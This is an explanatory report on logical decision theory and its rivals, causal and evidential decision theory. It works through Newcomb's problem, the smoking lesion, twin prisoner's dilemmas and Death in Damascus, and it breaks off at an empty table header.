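# Logical decision theory: choosing as if you set the output of your own decision procedure

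## What problem is logical decision theory meant to solve?

Logical decision theory (LDT) is a family of theories of rational choice, which are rules for determining what an agent ought to do, given what it believes and wants. The agent may be a person, a firm or a computer program. Philosophers have argued since the 1970s over two other such rules, causal decision theory and evidential decision theory. The people who developed LDT think both go wrong when someone has forecast the agent's choice, or when another agent reasons exactly as it does. In these situations, an event can closely match the agent's choice even though the choice does not cause it, and it is not obvious how a sensible agent should take this into account.

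### Expected utility, and two ways to read "if"

All the theories in this dispute tell an agent to maximise expected utility. The utility of an outcome is a number for how much the agent wants it. The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability if the agent performs the act:

EU(A) = P(S₁ if A) × U(A and S₁) + P(S₂ if A) × U(A and S₂) + …

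Here A is the act, and S₁, S₂ and so on are the states the world might be in, exactly one of which holds.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, by Paul Weirich, introduces the idea with a student who talks himself out of studying for an exam. He reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he should not bother. His argument appeals to dominance, the principle that one act is better than another if it has a better outcome in every state of the world. The argument fails because studying changes his chance of passing. Suppose that a pass is worth 100 to him, that the effort of studying subtracts 10, and that studying raises his chance of passing from 50% to 90%. Then studying has an expected utility of 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × (−10) = 80, and not studying has 0.5 × 100 = 50. Dominance is reliable only when the states do not depend on the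 act, and the decision theories differ largely in how they define "depend".

The formula does not specify how to interpret "the probability of S *if* A". In evidential decision theory (EDT), it is the ordinary conditional probability of S given that the agent has done A. She should therefore choose the act with the best expected outcome, given that she takes it. Causal decision theory (CDT) counts only what the act would bring about. Under CDT, anything the act cannot influence keeps the same probability whichever act she considers, and she should choose the act whose causal consequences are best in expectation.

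Ordinary English also has this distinction. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, a web page that argues for LDT, illustrates it with a standard pair of sentences about the Kennedy assassination. "If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, somebody else did" is plainly right, since somebody shot him. "If Oswald *hadn't* shot Kennedy, somebody else would have" is a much stranger claim, which only a believer in a second gunman would accept. EDT evaluates acts with conditionals of the "didn't" kind, and CDT uses the "hadn't" kind.

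The choice of reading makes no difference for the student. Learning that he has studied would be good news about his grade, and studying would also raise the grade. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a non-profit that works on AI safety), note in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) that the theories give the same advice when the only events that correlate with an act are those it causes. Most daily decisions are roughly like that. The theories' advice can differ only when an act also correlates with something it doesn't cause.

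### Three cases

The physicist William Newcomb devised the most famous such case, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes or box B alone. A predictor whose past forecasts were right 99% of the time has already set the contents of box B and left. It put in the million if it expected her to take only box B, and nothing if it expected her to take both. Dollars stand in for utility here and in the other cases.

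| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| She takes only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

An EDT agent takes one box. Given that she one-boxes, box B is 99% likely to be full, so one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Given that she two-boxes, box B is only 1% likely to be full, so two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. With these payoffs, one-boxing has the higher evidential value whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

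A CDT agent takes both boxes. Her choice cannot alter what the predictor did earlier, so she assigns the same probability *p* to box B being full whether she takes one box or two. One-boxing is then worth *p* × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth exactly $1,000 more, whatever *p* is. This is the student's argument again, except that here her act really cannot affect whether the box is full. But a good predictor can anticipate this reasoning, so CDT agents nearly always find box B empty and leave with $1,000.

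Causal decision theorists accept that one-boxers do better, but deny that this makes one-boxing rational. In their view, the predictor rewards irrationality. Some hold a position, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that it is rational to cultivate a one-boxing disposition in advance but still irrational to leave the $1,000 behind when choosing.

The smoking lesion problem seems to count against EDT. The case goes back to the philosopher Brian Skyrms in 1980. His version, quoted in Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory*, concerned a man deciding whether to accept Eggs Benedict for breakfast in a world where a lesion of the artery wall both hardens the arteries and gives people a taste for cholesterol. In the smoking version, a lesion causes cancer and also makes people love smoking, but smoking itself does not cause cancer. Of those with the lesion, 99% get a fatal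 cancer, compared with 1% of those without it. The agent values smoking at $1,000 and escaping death from cancer at $1,000,000, and she cannot tell whether she has the lesion.

A CDT agent smokes, since she enjoys it and it doesn't affect her chance of cancer. An EDT agent abstains, because smoking would be strong evidence that she has the arterial lesion. If exactly the people with the lesion smoke, she calculates the same expected values as in Newcomb's problem, $990,000 for abstaining and $11,000 for smoking. The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper had recognized in 1978 that the two kinds of case share a structure. But abstaining looks silly, because she gives up a pleasure to get better evidence about her health without improving it. The philosopher David Lewis called this habit managing the news.

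Readers can find it hard to keep the smoking story's assumptions in mind, because smoking does cause cancer. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) therefore replaces smoking with chewing gum. In this version, a gene causes both throat abscesses and a liking for gum, while chewing gum protects against abscesses. Chewing cuts the death rate from 99% to 89% among people who have the gene, and from 11% to 8% among people who lack it. Gum-chewers still die far more often than other people, because most of them have the gene. An agent who avoids gum because of that statistic makes her own death more likely.

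The lesion case is limited as an argument against EDT because an agent who loves smoking can usually notice that she does. Once she has, lighting a cigarette gives her no further evidence about whether she has the lesion, so she may as well enjoy it. Philosophers call this the tickle defence, and a version of EDT that includes it recommends smoking. The same version also recommends two-boxing in Newcomb's problem, which some defenders of EDT might not want. Yudkowsky and Soares concede the point about the lesion problem. They call it "badly confused" because it requires agents who do not know their own desires, recommend that philosophers drop it, and rest their own case against EDT on other examples. The problem is still used in the literature, and in this report, because it is a simple illustration of the objection to EDT.

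The prisoner's dilemma is the standard example of a game where each player does better by betraying the other, or defecting, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. In the version relevant here, the agent plays against her psychological twin, who reasons just as she does. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. They choose in separate rooms, without communicating, and both know how alike they are.

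A CDT agent defects because she can't affect her twin's choice in the other room, and defecting pays her $1,000 more whatever the twin does. The twin reasons the same way, so each leaves with $1,000. An EDT agent cooperates because her own cooperation would be strong evidence that her twin cooperates too. The four payoffs are the same as in Newcomb's problem, with the twin's choice in place of the predictor's forecast, and Lewis argued in 1979 that for each player the game *is* a Newcomb problem.

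Milder versions of these problems occur in real life. People who reason similarly, though not identically, do face each other in prisoner's dilemmas. Arbital gives the example of a voter in a large election. Under CDT, her vote almost certainly changes nothing, but many other people may be deciding whether to vote by much the same reasoning.

### What neither theory gets right

Critics of each standard theory think it gets some cases right and others wrong. Someone who favors one-boxing will think CDT fails in Newcomb's problem and against the twin, but will have to admit that it handles the lesion well. By the same standard, EDT handles the first two cases well and fails in the third. The result is a stalemate. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a paper by Soares and the philosopher Benjamin Levinstein, observes that neither theory has won over enough critics to become the consensus.

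An agent who wanted the best results overall would one-box and also smoke, but there seemed to be no principled way to do both. In each case, a process she cannot affect settles whether she gets the million, and then she decides whether to take a sure $1,000. Any reason to pass up the $1,000 in one case therefore seems to apply in the other. In 1969 Nozick, who leaned towards taking both boxes, challenged one-boxers to explain how Newcomb's problem differs from the cases in which everyone should take the extra benefit.

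Yudkowsky answers Nozick by asking what a CDT agent would bind herself to do in each case. If she could bind herself to take only one box before the predictor makes its forecast, she would, because doing so causes the predictor to fill the box. If she could bind herself never to smoke, she would refuse, because the promise would deprive her of a pleasure without changing her chance of cancer. So the cases differ even by CDT's own standards. This is a fair answer, but it does not yet show that she should one-box without having bound herself. A causal decision theorist can say that the only difference is that the early promise causes the million to appear and the late choice does not.

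LDT's advocates distinguish the predictor from the lesion because the predictor worked out what the agent would decide and the lesion did not. To forecast her choice well, the predictor had to go through her reasoning, or something equivalent, to see what she would choose. Her twin goes through it too. An agent's *decision procedure* is the method that takes her from beliefs, goals and observations to an action. LDT's advocates treat it as a mathematical function, which gives the same output for the same input wherever it is computed. On this view, her deliberation determines the function's output both in her own head and in any accurate forecast.

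This leads to the principle that defines the family, which Arbital words as "Choose as if controlling the logical output of your decision algorithm." An agent who follows it one-boxes, because if her procedure returns "one box", the predictor has probably filled the box. She cooperates with her twin for a similar reason. She also smokes, because whether the lesion causes cancer doesn't depend on what her decision procedure returns.

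| Case | What her act cannot cause | CDT | EDT | LDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | The contents of box B | Both boxes | One box | One box |
| Smoking lesion | Whether she has the lesion | Smoke | Abstain | Smoke |
| Twin prisoner's dilemma | The twin's move | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |

The right-hand column shows why the theory is attractive. Accepting the theory doesn't require believing that a choice sends a signal into the past, and Yudkowsky and Soares say explicitly that their agent doesn't believe this. But the agent does have to imagine a fixed function giving a different answer from the one it actually gives, which is hard to make precise.

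### Where the idea came from

Parts of the idea are older than the name. In his 1985 book *Metamagical Themas*, Douglas Hofstadter introduced *superrationality*, the idea that equally rational players in a symmetric game should expect to reach the same answer and should choose with that in mind. The philosopher David Gauthier argued in 1994 for choosing among whole policies instead of single acts. Gary Drescher's *Good and Real* (2006) brought the subject close to its present form. Arbital also reports an example from Drescher that makes settling a fact about the past seem somewhat less strange. If you raise your hand today, you ensure the truth of the statement that the universe a billion years ago was in a state that would lead, under physical law, to your raising it today, and you do this without influencing the distant past.

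The first full proposals appeared on LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky had started in February 2009. Yudkowsky had been referring there to a "timeless" decision theory without publishing it. In August 2009 Wei Dai, who saw little hope that it would appear soon, posted an alternative, *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009). Dai asks the reader to imagine being an AI that knows its own source code, S, has received an input, X, and must choose an output, Y. Any program that runs S on X will get Y back, and so will any program that runs differently written but logically equivalent code. Dai suggests that the physical world can also be treated as a program that contains S. The AI should therefore consider what each possible Y would lead to in all of these programs, and return the Y with the best expected results. Dai deliberately left a large gap in the design by having the AI estimate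 these consequences with a "mathematical intuition subroutine" without saying how to build one.

Yudkowsky posted a summary, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, within the week and followed it with a long paper in 2010. The paper presents the theory as a formal version of Hofstadter's superrationality and argues that a CDT or EDT agent that could rewrite itself would choose to imitate the new theory across a large class of problems. People who think of agents as code take this kind of result seriously, because a program that would replace its own decision rule at the first opportunity seems badly designed. In 2017, Yudkowsky and Soares restated the approach for academic philosophers as functional decision theory.

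### How the members of the family differ

Most of what people mean by LDT falls under three named theories, which differ mainly in how an agent uses what it observes.

Timeless decision theory (TDT), the 2010 version, adds points to the diagrams statisticians use to represent causes. These points stand for the results of abstract computations, and the agent treats her choice as one of those results. She still updates on her observations in the usual way before she chooses.

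Updateless decision theory (UDT), which grew out of Dai's post, drops that step. Even after making an observation, a UDT agent picks what is best from the standpoint she held before any observation. In the 2009 version, the agent selected an output for the input she received. In February 2010 Dai revised it so that she selects a whole *policy*, a plan that assigns an action to every observation she might make. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* now defines the theory this way.

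Functional decision theory (FDT) is roughly a combination of the two. It uses diagrams like TDT's and has the agent intervene on the output of her decision function, but like UDT, it has her compare her options without first revising her probabilities based on what she sees. The 2017 paper states its formula for single actions, though in a footnote it prefers the version that ranges over policies. TDT, UDT and FDT all one-box, smoke and cooperate in the three cases above, because the agent observes nothing relevant before choosing. They no longer all agree when she can see into the box.

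## How does an agent choose the output of its own decision procedure?

An agent who follows logical decision theory supposes that her decision procedure returns "one box" and works out what else would then be true. She does the same for "both boxes" and compares the two. She needs a rule for which facts to change along with the output and which to leave alone. Among logical decision theories, FDT has the most explicit rule.

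### What changes along with the output

Suppose two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe are both adding 6288 and 1048. If one shows 7336, the other almost certainly does too. Neither display affects the other, but they match because both depend on the same sum. When two physical systems compute the same function, Yudkowsky and Soares say that the behaviour of each *subjunctively depends* on that function.

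Two calculators can agree on a sum without a common cause in their history. Any two calculators on Earth share some history, but if humans and aliens had each discovered arithmetic and built calculators on different sides of the universe, their machines would also agree about 6288 + 1048.

Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. If a scribe in Paris copies down whatever her calculator displays, what she writes depends on the display both causally and subjunctively, because she would have written something different if the display had been different. Correlation alone is not enough. Suppose her calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink. If she had bought a green calculator instead, the one in Tokyo would still be pink.

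When an FDT agent imagines a different output, she changes everything that subjunctively depends on it and holds the rest fixed. Her twin's move and a good predictor's forecast both change. The predictor doesn't have to simulate her. In one example from *Cheating Death in Damascus*, it consults a reliable appointment book to find where she will be, and the entry still depends on what her procedure returns.

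A predictor's good track record is not enough reason for an FDT agent to take only one box, though. Suppose that 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes, and that the predictor looks only at eye colour. A blue-eyed FDT agent who knows this takes both boxes, since her eyes would be blue whatever her procedure returned.

### The three formulas

EDT, CDT and FDT calculate the expected utility of an action *a* in different ways:

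EDT: E(V | ACT = a, OBS = x)

CDT: E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x)

FDT: E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

V is the utility of the outcome, and E is its average under P, the agent's probabilities. The vertical bar means "given". ACT is what she physically does, OBS is what she observes, and x is the observation she has actually made. G is a graph whose arrows show which variables depend on which. FDT(P, G, x) is the output of her decision function for the inputs P, G and x.

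The *do* operation, introduced by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, sets a variable to a chosen value from outside, then recalculates only the variables that that variable's arrows lead to. Conditioning, which EDT uses, also revises beliefs about whatever might have led to the act. Imagine someone choosing between a $1 bill and a $100 bill. If you learn that she took the $1, you may suspect that she had a good reason, such as a stranger nearby paying $1,000 for $1 bills. But had she taken the $1 instead of the $100, she would be $99 poorer.

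Yudkowsky and Soares use this difference to construct a problem in which EDT does badly. In their cosmic ray problem, an agent chooses between a $1 bill and a $100 bill. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray makes her take the bill she would otherwise have left, in which case she needs a $1,000 medical check-up. An EDT agent who expects to take the $1 treats taking the $100 as evidence that a ray has struck her, so she takes the $1, as she expected. An agent who intervenes on her act or her function takes the $100.

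In the FDT formula, the agent's model contains a variable for the result of the calculation she is performing on that model. This looks circular, but Yudkowsky and Soares say it is harmless. She only has to name the output, without knowing its value, and a theorem that Stephen Kleene published in 1938 shows how a program can contain an accurate description of itself. The formula also puts the observation x inside the function instead of after the conditioning bar, which is unusual. This placement matters only when she sees something that bears on the prediction, as she would if the boxes were transparent.

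### Newcomb's problem, node by node

A CDT agent's graph of Newcomb's problem starts with her predisposition to take one box or two. Arrows run from it to her act and to the prediction. A separate node represents whether the predictor is accurate this time, with a 99% chance that it is. The prediction determines the contents of box B, and those contents and her act determine the payoff. An FDT agent draws nearly the same graph, but replaces the predisposition with the output of her decision function. The two agents intervene on different nodes. In the table, *p* is the CDT agent's probability that box B is full.

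| Node | CDT sets the act to "one box" | FDT sets the function's output to "one box" |
|---|---|---|
| Predisposition or function | Unchanged | Set to "one box" |
| Act | Set to "one box" | Becomes "one box" |
| Predictor's accuracy | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Prediction | Unchanged | "One box", with probability 99% |
| Box B | Full with probability *p*, as before | Full with probability 99% |
| Expected payoff | *p* × $1,000,000 | $990,000 |

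If the FDT agent instead sets the output to "both boxes", box B is only 1% likely to be full and her expected payoff is $11,000, so she takes one box. When the CDT agent sets her act to "both boxes", *p* does not change, so she still expects $1,000 more than she would get from taking one box.

FDT's two totals are the same as EDT's, but the EDT agent's choice depends on her having some doubt about what she will do. If she is certain that she will take both boxes, one-boxing has probability zero, so she cannot condition on it and takes both. The FDT agent compares the totals without using a forecast of her own choice.

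By the end of her reasoning, an FDT agent is almost sure that she will take only box B and that it is full. She still doesn't take the $1,000 in the other box, because when she imagines doing so, she has to imagine her function returning "both boxes", and in that case the predictor has probably left box B empty. Her confidence that box B is full depends on her function returning "one box", so she can't keep that confidence when she supposes that the function returns something else.

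Causal decision theorists will object that two-boxing still dominates, since it pays $1,000 more whatever the box contains. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that "holding everything else fixed" already assumes CDT's way of imagining alternatives. They compare this to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum remains 7336. If the agent instead holds fixed the match between prediction and choice, switching to two boxes makes her worse off. Each theory has its own version of dominance, so dominance can't settle which theory is right.

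### The smoking lesion

In the FDT agent's graph of the smoking lesion problem, her decision function has an arrow to her act but none to cancer. To show how the lesion also affects her act, Yudkowsky and Soares give her two possible sets of desires. She values smoking at $1,000 if she has the lesion and at −$1 if she doesn't. The same decision theory can return different actions for different desires, so the graph needs a node for each output. The lesion determines which output controls her body, and she does not know which one it is.

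Consider the output that goes with a love of smoking. Let *p* be her probability of having the lesion, and *q* her probability that the procedure with the other desires would return "smoke". At the cancer rates given earlier, her chance of survival is worth $10,000 with the lesion and $990,000 without it, so the two options come to:

Smoke: *p* × ($10,000 + $1,000) + (1 − *p*) × ($990,000 + *q* × $1,000)

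Refrain: *p* × $10,000 + (1 − *p*) × ($990,000 + *q* × $1,000)

Smoking is better by *p* × $1,000. The second half of each line is the same because, if she lacks the lesion, the other output controls her body and the one she sets has no effect. Setting the output never changes *p*, so she has no reason to abstain.

Writing the problem out this way also shows that it is unfair to EDT. If everyone in the population followed EDT, nobody would smoke, and smoking could not correlate with the lesion. The statistics that lead the EDT agent not to smoke must therefore come from people who decide differently from her, and she must falsely believe that they decide as she does.

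The formulas above have no notation for that kind of error. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that decision theorists call their probabilities subjective but don't distinguish them from objective ones. Sjölander models the lesion problem with structural equations, which express each variable as a function of its causes and a random term. Two extra variables represent the agent's picture of the world and the decision theory she follows. The model can therefore represent an agent who follows EDT correctly but is wrong about the population she belongs to.

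Sjölander's decision-theory variable and FDT's added node both put the agent's way of deciding into the graph, but the variable ranges over whole theories, such as EDT and CDT, while the node ranges over the possible outputs of one procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares considered having their agent ask "What if I used a different decision function?" but rejected the idea because a predictor forecasts the function she actually uses. She would still have to imagine that function behaving differently to keep the forecast in line with her choice.

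### Death in Damascus

A man meets Death in Damascus, and Death tells him, "I am coming for you tomorrow." The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him the next day, as planned. Gibbard and Harper brought this story into decision theory in 1978. *Cheating Death in Damascus* uses a version in which the agent values her life at $1,000 and fleeing costs $1. Death has already chosen a city based on a perfect forecast of where she will be, and she dies if she is in that city.

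CDT's advice to her is unstable. Suppose she is 90% confident that she will stay in Damascus. She is then 90% confident that Death will be there too, and under CDT she treats his location as fixed whatever she does. Staying is worth 0.1 × $1,000 = $100, and fleeing is worth 0.9 × $1,000 − $1 = $899, so she should flee. But once she expects to flee, she expects Death in Aleppo, and staying looks better.

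James M. Joyce, a philosopher who defends CDT, has her adjust her confidence step by step until neither option looks better. If *s* is her probability of staying, this happens when $1,000 × (1 − *s*) = $1,000 × *s* − $1, so *s* is 50.05%. Joyce says she may then do either. Frank Arntzenius, who has a similar account, thinks CDT determines only what she should believe at that point, not what she should do. If she follows those odds, she pays to flee almost half the time and always dies.

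In the FDT agent's graph, arrows run from her function to her own location and to Death's. If the output is "stay", she dies in Damascus and her payoff is $0. If it is "flee", she dies in Aleppo and loses $1. She stays, and reflecting on her choice gives her no reason to change it.

Wasting a dollar is a small loss, and Gibbard and Harper thought the instability reflected her real situation, since whichever city she picks, she would have lived had she picked the other. But the philosopher Arif Ahmed devised a version with more at stake. In his version, fleeing is free, and for $1 she can buy a truly random coin whose landing Death cannot predict. Letting the coin decide gives her a 50% chance of living, so buying it is worth $499 after the $1 price. A CDT agent turns it down because she always thinks at least one city has a 50% chance or better of being free of Death, so going there looks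 worth at least $500. An FDT agent buys the coin because she compares $499 with the $0 she gets from either city without it.

One could try to repair CDT so that it recommends the coin. A repair is harder for another variant in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, where CDT's own dominance principle forbids the best option. The agent can go to either city for free or climb Mount Olympus for $1,001. If she dies on Olympus, she gets to talk with the gods, which leaves her $500 ahead after paying for the climb. If she survives there, she ends up $1 behind. For any fixed location of Death, both cities are better than the mountain. If he is on Olympus, for example, she would survive in either city and gain $1,000. So CDT rules out the climb, and a CDT agent dies in a city with nothing. An FDT agent considers only the cases in which Death is where she is. These are worth $0 in either city and $500 on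 Olympus, so she climbs.

These cases are good evidence against CDT. They are weaker evidence for FDT in particular, because an EDT agent also stays in Damascus, buys the coin and climbs the mountain.

### Choosing a rule instead of an act

FDT changes CDT in more than one way, though the added node can make this hard to see. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) separate the changes in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*. In a mechanised graph, each ordinary variable has an extra parent, its mechanism, which determines how the variable responds to its other causes. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's *decision rule*. In Newcomb's problem, arrows run from the rule to the decision and, through the predictor's mechanism, to the prediction.

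An EDT agent conditions on her decision, which gives her evidence about her decision rule and therefore about the prediction. A CDT agent intervenes on her decision, which removes the arrow from the rule to the decision, so the decision is no longer evidence about the prediction. For FDT, MacDermott and colleagues write E(U | do(D̃ = d̃)), where U is utility, D̃ is the decision rule and d̃ is a particular rule the agent might follow. Setting the rule changes both the decision and the prediction.

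They describe FDT as a version of CDT in which the agent chooses a rule instead of an act, and in which "cause" is logical rather than physical. Choosing a rule is enough for one-boxing, even with ordinary physical causes, because the prediction depends on the agent's rule. But it is not enough for cooperating with a twin who runs the same source code. If the agent imagines a physical change to only her own copy of the code, the other copy goes on as before, and she should defect. To cooperate, she has to imagine the code itself giving a different result wherever it runs.

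| Theory | What the agent does in her model | Newcomb's problem | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Conditions on the act | One box | Cooperate |
| CDT | Sets the act | Both boxes | Defect |
| Updateless CDT | Sets the rule, with physical causes | One box | Defect |
| FDT | Sets the rule, with logical causes | One box | Cooperate |

The third row shows that an agent can one-box without relying on logical causes, the most contested part of the theory, if she is willing to choose rules. She needs logical causes when her rule has no physical effect on the other agent's.

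She would also need a way to learn what those causes are. An EDT agent can learn what she needs by watching similar people face the same choice. A CDT agent can in principle run a randomised trial, provided that someone outside the situation assigns the acts and the predictor can't foresee the assignment. But nobody can randomly assign a different answer to a fixed computation, and MacDermott and colleagues say we cannot yet explain how an FDT agent could learn her graph even in principle. Yudkowsky and Soares, whose formula takes the graph as given, call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. A separate question is whether it makes sense to suppose that a fixed function has a different output.

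An agent could *condition* on her rule instead of intervening on it, which may be easier because it would require only observed correlations. MacDermott and colleagues call this updateless EDT. They think it differs from FDT only in cases that philosophers already consider doubtful, such as the smoking lesion, and conclude that it is probably an adequate substitute.

### It depends how the predictor does it

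These formulas don't specify which arrows an agent should draw for a particular predictor. That depends on how the predictor makes its forecast, which most discussions of Newcomb's problem leave vague. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, the statistician Neal (2026) argues that 57 years of debate have produced no consensus because of this vagueness. Neal describes two methods of prediction in detail and concludes that the agent should take one box under one method and two boxes under the other.

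A predictor could sort people into categories by traits such as birthplace, height and whether they have taken a philosophy course, then use data on how often people in each category take one box. In one of Neal's examples, 80% of people are in a category where 5% take one box, and the other 20% are in a category where 55% do. The predictor forecasts one-boxing for everyone in the smaller category and for a randomly chosen 13.9% of the larger one. Its forecasts are then right about 77% of the time for both one-boxers and two-boxers, far above the 50.05% at which EDT starts to favour one box. The scheme needs no future technology, but collecting the data would involve deceiving many test subjects.

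Neal says to take both boxes here. Something links the participant's choice to the forecast, perhaps her upbringing or her genes, but like the lesion, it stays the same whether or not she leaves $1,000 behind. Neal also imagines a predictor who makes the same forecast for everybody, based on what most people in the population do. Then either every participant finds the million or none does, so those who take both boxes always leave with $1,000 more than those who take one. EDT still recommends one box to anyone who thinks her own choice is typical.

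An FDT agent takes both boxes if the forecast depends only on traits like her height, as she did with the eye-colour predictor. But the predictor's data came from other people's choices. If those people reasoned much as she does, their choices may partly depend on the function she is computing, in which case the forecast does too. How much it depends on that function is unknown, because FDT needs a measure of how similar two procedures are, and *Cheating Death in Damascus* states that there isn't a full theory of this yet.

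Neal thinks that to reach near-perfect accuracy, say 99.99%, the predictor would have to simulate the participant's thoughts in detail, including whether her pencil lead breaks while she works out what to do. This may never be possible for humans, but a computer program would be easy to copy and run ahead of time. Neal assumes a functionalist view of consciousness, which holds that a mind depends on what a system does, not what it is made of. On this view the simulation is conscious, and a participant who is deliberating cannot tell whether she is real or simulated.

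This changes CDT's answer. Suppose she assigns probability one half to each possibility and wants the real participant to do well even if she is the simulation. Taking one box costs $1,000 if she is real, but *causes* the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real box if she is simulated. The expected gain from one-boxing is 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500, so CDT, EDT and FDT now all recommend taking one box.

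Neal also considers a variant where the predictor runs three simulations and follows the majority. The participant then does best by taking one box with a probability of about 99.98%, which earns her an extra eight cents on average. Neal takes this to refute the idea that a real participant and her simulations must all make the same choice. FDT can accommodate the result, since the function could return a probability instead of a choice. Every copy would then use the same probability, even if some copies ended up choosing differently.

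The two approaches lead to different choices if the simulation reproduces the participant's reasoning without being conscious. She knows that she is conscious, so she can rule out being the simulation, and Neal would then treat the case like prediction by category and take both boxes. An FDT agent would still take one box, because the simulation computes her decision function whether or not it is conscious.

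## When should agents that reason alike cooperate?

A psychological twin is a simpler case than a predictor because she is known to choose her move by the same reasoning as the agent. As before, joint cooperation pays each player $1,000,000, joint defection pays each $1,000, and a lone defector gets $1,001,000 while the other gets nothing. Under LDT, EDT and Hofstadter's superrationality, the agent should cooperate, but for different reasons. Those reasons start to matter once the other player is only somewhat like the agent.

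### The twin argument

An FDT agent reasons as follows:

1. My twin and I are computing the same function on the same inputs.
2. A function has one output for each input, so this one returns "cooperate" in both rooms or "defect" in both rooms.
3. If it returns "cooperate", I get $1,000,000. If it returns "defect", I get $1,000.
4. I prefer $1,000,000, so the function returns "cooperate".

Going through the first three steps is part of computing the function, so whatever she concludes is the function's output. This is why she can move in the last step from what she wants to a fact about mathematics, though it may look like a leap. Yudkowsky and Soares have their agent finish with the words "this course of reasoning hereby concludes *cooperate*".

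An agent who reasons this way compares only her own payoffs, so she would cooperate even with a twin she detested. She doesn't need a promise from the twin or the prospect of a second round. But she would defect against someone who was going to cooperate whatever her procedure returned, because she would then collect $1,001,000.

### Lewis's case for defecting

David Lewis thought the two players should defect no matter how alike they are. In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979), he says the best way to predict whether he will defect is to put a replica of him in a replica of his predicament and see what it does. The other prisoner can serve as the replica. But however good a replica she is, Lewis argues, she will do the same thing whatever he does, so he gets $1,000 more by defecting than he would have got by cooperating.

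The argument for defecting is strong. Suppose the twin has already written her move on a card, and a friend who wants the agent to do well has read it. Whichever move is on the card, the friend will hope that the agent defects. It is awkward for a theory of self-interested choice to recommend cooperating when a better-informed friend hopes the agent will defect.

An FDT agent can reply that the friend is hoping for something that cannot happen. If the friend tells her what the card says, she has an input that her twin lacked, so they are no longer computing the same function on the same input. If the friend stays silent, she could defect alone only if the same function gave two different outputs for the same input. Lewis could agree that this won't happen, but his claim is about what *would* happen if she defected, and he holds the twin's move fixed because nothing she does can affect what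 happens in the other room.

So the two sides can agree about how the game will go, but they disagree about what to hold fixed, as they do over dominance in Newcomb's problem. Lewis's approach is the ordinary one for physical events, and it doesn't require imagining that a function gives an answer it does not give. Its drawback is that his agent gives weight to two outcomes, lone defection and lone cooperation, that she knows can't happen with a perfect twin.

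The philosopher John Leslie (1991) thought Lewis had missed the force of his own points. Leslie imagines having a double in the other half of the universe who does whatever he does. To kill a bird there, he only has to throw a stone here. He calls this "quasi-causing" the bird's death. He says it isn't true causation but is just as good for guaranteeing that something gets done. The term fits what an FDT agent believes about her twin. Lewis could accept the term, though, and still deny that quasi-causing something is a reason to act.

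Cooperating with a twin may instead seem sensible because people are thinking as members of a group, as Hurley (1991) suggests in *Newcomb's problem, prisoners' dilemma, and collective action*. Two prisoners acting together can cause the outcome they would agree on. In Newcomb's problem, people may make the natural but unwarranted assumption that they share such a power with the predictor. If Hurley is right about the psychology, the appeal of cooperating with a twin is weak evidence for LDT, because it comes from group reasoning that LDT doesn't use. The four-step argument would then have to persuade people without support from that intuition.

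### Superrationality

Hofstadter's argument for cooperation starts from rationality and doesn't mention functions. If reasoning can find the right move in a symmetric game, every player who reasons well will find it, and they will all make the same move. A player who sees this only has to work out which move is best if everyone makes it, which in the prisoner's dilemma is cooperation.

Hofstadter (1985) tried the idea on twenty acquaintances. Each chose a single move, cooperate or defect, to play against all nineteen others. Two cooperators got $3 each and two defectors got $1 each. If only one of the pair defected, the defector got $5 and the cooperator got nothing. Fourteen people defected and six cooperated, so each defector earned $43 and each cooperator $15. If everyone had cooperated, each would have earned $57.

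The players were in identical positions but did not reach the same answer. Superrationality applies only if the others are equally rational and reason the same way, and a player who wrongly assumes this ends up worse off. An FDT agent would first want to know how many of the other nineteen used a decision procedure similar to her own.

Hofstadter's Platonia dilemma shows that reasoning alike does not always mean acting alike. A trillionaire writes to twenty leading rational thinkers and offers a billion dollars to whoever replies, provided exactly one of them does. Nobody wins if all twenty reply or if all twenty stay silent, so the answer they share has to be a probability of replying. If each replies with probability 1/20, the chance of exactly one reply is 20 × (1/20) × (19/20)¹⁹, or about 38%. An FDT agent who knew that the other nineteen shared her procedure would get the same result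 by letting her function return a probability.

Hofstadter worked from examples like these and did not turn them into a general theory. FDT does not require a symmetric game, since an FDT agent considers what the other player's move depends on. But two agents that share a decision function are guaranteed to produce the same output only when they receive the same input. If one twin sits in a red room and the other in a blue one, each needs some reason to think that the colour makes no difference to their choices.

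An EDT agent's reason to cooperate is that doing so would be good news about her twin. This reason can apply when neither of the others does. Suppose some schools make their pupils generous, the two players went to the same school, and the agent can't tell how it affected her. An EDT agent may cooperate because this would be evidence that the school made both of them generous. An FDT agent treats the school like the smoking lesion, because the school's effect on the other player stays the same whatever her procedure returns. She therefore defects unless the other player also deliberates as she does.

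| | Why the other player should match | When the reason lapses |
|---|---|---|
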